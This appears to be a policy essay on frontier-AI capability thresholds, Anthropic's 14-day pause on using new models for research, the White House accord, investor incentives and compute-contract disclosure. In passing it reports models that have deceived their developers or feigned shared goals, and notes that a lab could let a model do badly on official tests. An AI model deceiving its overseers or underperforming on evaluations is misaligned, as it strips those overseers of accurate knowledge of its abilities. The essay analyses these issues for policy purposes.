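The threshold required less of Anthropic than its name suggests. Zinner lists plans for more security research, systematic tests of whether models behave as intended, and an "eyes on everything" programme to record critical AI development and look for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop training, and the filing gave no date for the promised further reports.

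Anthropic did take one precaution the day before it declared the threshold met. When it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it said it had limited some of their abilities in training to roughly the level of an earlier model, Opus 5.5. These included designing better language-model architectures and writing faster code for AI chips. Yang Liang points out that a release note can't establish whether the limits work or whether they slow Anthropic's research overall.

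### Two weeks of waiting

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the delay could grow over time. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

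Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for a longer wait, required by law, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The wait would start when a laboratory finished a significantly better model, whether or not it had shown the model to anyone. The laboratory could apparently sell the model during the wait, so money would keep coming in.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated how much time these measures would buy in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026):

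| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model improvement | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In Lifland's model, the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue, though he thinks the model slightly understates the delay. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the laboratory applies each wait throughout the period of rapid progress. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would be enough to reach a critical level, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

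Investors did not seem to mind the wait. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that day, according to Parekh, after dipping below the $83 offer price the week before. If investors had expected Anthropic to lose much of its lead by waiting, the price should have fallen, though one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a share that had just moved so much.

### The White House accord

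The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, has no provision that takes effect when an AI system reaches a set level of capability. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

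According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines fall 93 and 124 days after the companies signed the agreement. Anthropic went public between the signing and the first deadline, so its new shareholders bought in before it had to have an outside auditor.

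Nobody can argue about whether a fixed date has arrived. The dates also apply to six companies at once, which reduces the fear of falling behind. But the companies would have had the same deadlines even if a model far more dangerous than Mythos had appeared in October.

### Hidden capabilities and staged ones

If a public demonstration triggers the rule, a laboratory can avoid it by keeping its best model private. The wider public can't get excited about a model it hasn't heard of, but large investors can still see it under confidentiality agreements. A laboratory could also let a model do badly in its official tests. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which makes concealment harder in a company of thousands, though employees may not know which results matter.

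A laboratory may want to trigger the rule, because announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also suggests that it is very capable. By one rough estimate, Mythos added about $70 billion to Anthropic's valuation in April. Two weeks without using a model for research would be a small loss by comparison. There's no good evidence that Anthropic exaggerated Mythos to raise money, and outside companies tested it. The incentive to trigger the rule would still be weaker if an independent evaluator had to confirm the capability and if the required action were more burdensome.

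An honest announcement that a safety threshold has been met can also attract investors. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. That finding may alarm a safety researcher and encourage an investor to buy. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, AI that improves AI was the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. Buyers of the shares were therefore paying partly for the capability that the threshold was meant to guard against. They paid $83 a share, 12% above the middle of the proposed range, eight days after Anthropic declared the threshold met. Several other factors could explain that price, but the disclosure clearly didn't drive buyers away.

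Officials could keep a trigger confidential until they had acted, which would reduce the advertising. But rivals and the public could not check whether anyone had acted, and a leak would probably attract even more attention.

### When the money comes first

Rules triggered by a public demonstration will often take effect late because insiders already know what the system can do. Reporters had heard of Mythos by March. METR's review of models from July came out in November, 113 days after the date it covered. Microsoft knew what OpenAI could do long before the public saw ChatGPT, and had been preparing its $10 billion investment for months.

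Investors sometimes commit money before a laboratory has demonstrated anything. Safe Superintelligence raised $3 billion with no product, and Edison's backers paid for his research 14 months before he showed them a lamp. Neither investment could have set off a capability trigger. A compute trigger would take effect later, when the laboratory began a large training run. That may be soon enough, because a laboratory with money but no chips can't yet build a dangerous model.

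*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that people in 2020 might well have promised to pause if AI systems deceived their developers or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done these things, or come close, and development has continued. The essay concludes that companies should now act as if they had made the promise. A company could reply that most of this behaviour occurred in artificial tests and has turned out to be less dangerous than people in 2020 would have guessed. That may be true, but a laboratory can say the same each time it passes a threshold, so someone who gains nothing from continued development needs to decide whether a rule has been triggered.

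Anthropic's own proposals show how hard it could be for an outside judge to block a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a draft bill leaked in October would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses almost the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, but only to decide what developers must assess and report. The Next Web reported that under the draft, officials would have had to show a court that the danger was imminent. A judge who has to weigh forecasts of an attack is unlikely to rule before investors commit their money. Under Amodei's less demanding November proposal, an agency could use a defined administrative process to block a model that presented an unacceptable risk.

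### Starting the clock earlier

Acting on internal evaluations would remove much of the delay. Amodei proposes that companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and that outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. An evaluator who sees results as they come in can notice that a model has crossed a threshold months before the public does. But although METR had unusually deep access in 2026, its conclusions took months to appear, and much of the evidence was missing. Embedded evaluators would need the right to alert a regulator immediately, without waiting for a redacted report.

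Lifland and colleagues prefer capping the compute that laboratories use for AI research, because regulators could impose a cap without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is. Inspectors would have to distinguish research from customer use on the same machines, which is difficult but probably easier than forecasting a model's abilities.

A laboratory could also agree terms with its investors before any demonstration. Google has made up to $30 billion of its investment in Anthropic conditional on performance targets. Under a similar contract, investors could withhold an instalment until an evaluator accepted the laboratory's safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough. But investors who would insist on this would be hard to find, and with offers arriving at twice the last valuation, a laboratory could take money from someone who didn't.

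OpenAI tried another kind of advance agreement. *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that the company had capped its shareholders' returns to give itself less reason to chase unlimited profit with a dangerous system. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Anthropic's advance agreement has so far lasted through its listing. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally appoint a majority of the directors, and the new shareholders accepted this when they bought. However, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and by Mowshowitz's reading they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

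Requiring companies to disclose large compute contracts looks more practical, because a signed contract is easy to recognize and the machines usually arrive later. Existing law already forces some of this disclosure incidentally. SpaceX published the price of the Colossus 1 lease because it was about to list its shares. Anthropic's April contracts with its cloud suppliers became public only in October, with its own listing documents, and the total value of its commitments, which Rijo reported, came out a week later.

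Listed US companies must report a major contract within four business days, though routine contracts are exempt unless the business depends on them. Extending a similar duty to every frontier laboratory, listed or not, would give officials notice before almost any new building opened. Rented machines are harder to cover because they can become available quickly. Anthropic, for example, expected to have all of Colossus 1 within a month. A 30-day waiting period before a laboratory could start using machines under a very large lease, modelled on merger review, would cover that gap with a modest burden. It would also delay a laboratory that only wanted the machines to serve its customers, as Anthropic urgently did that spring.
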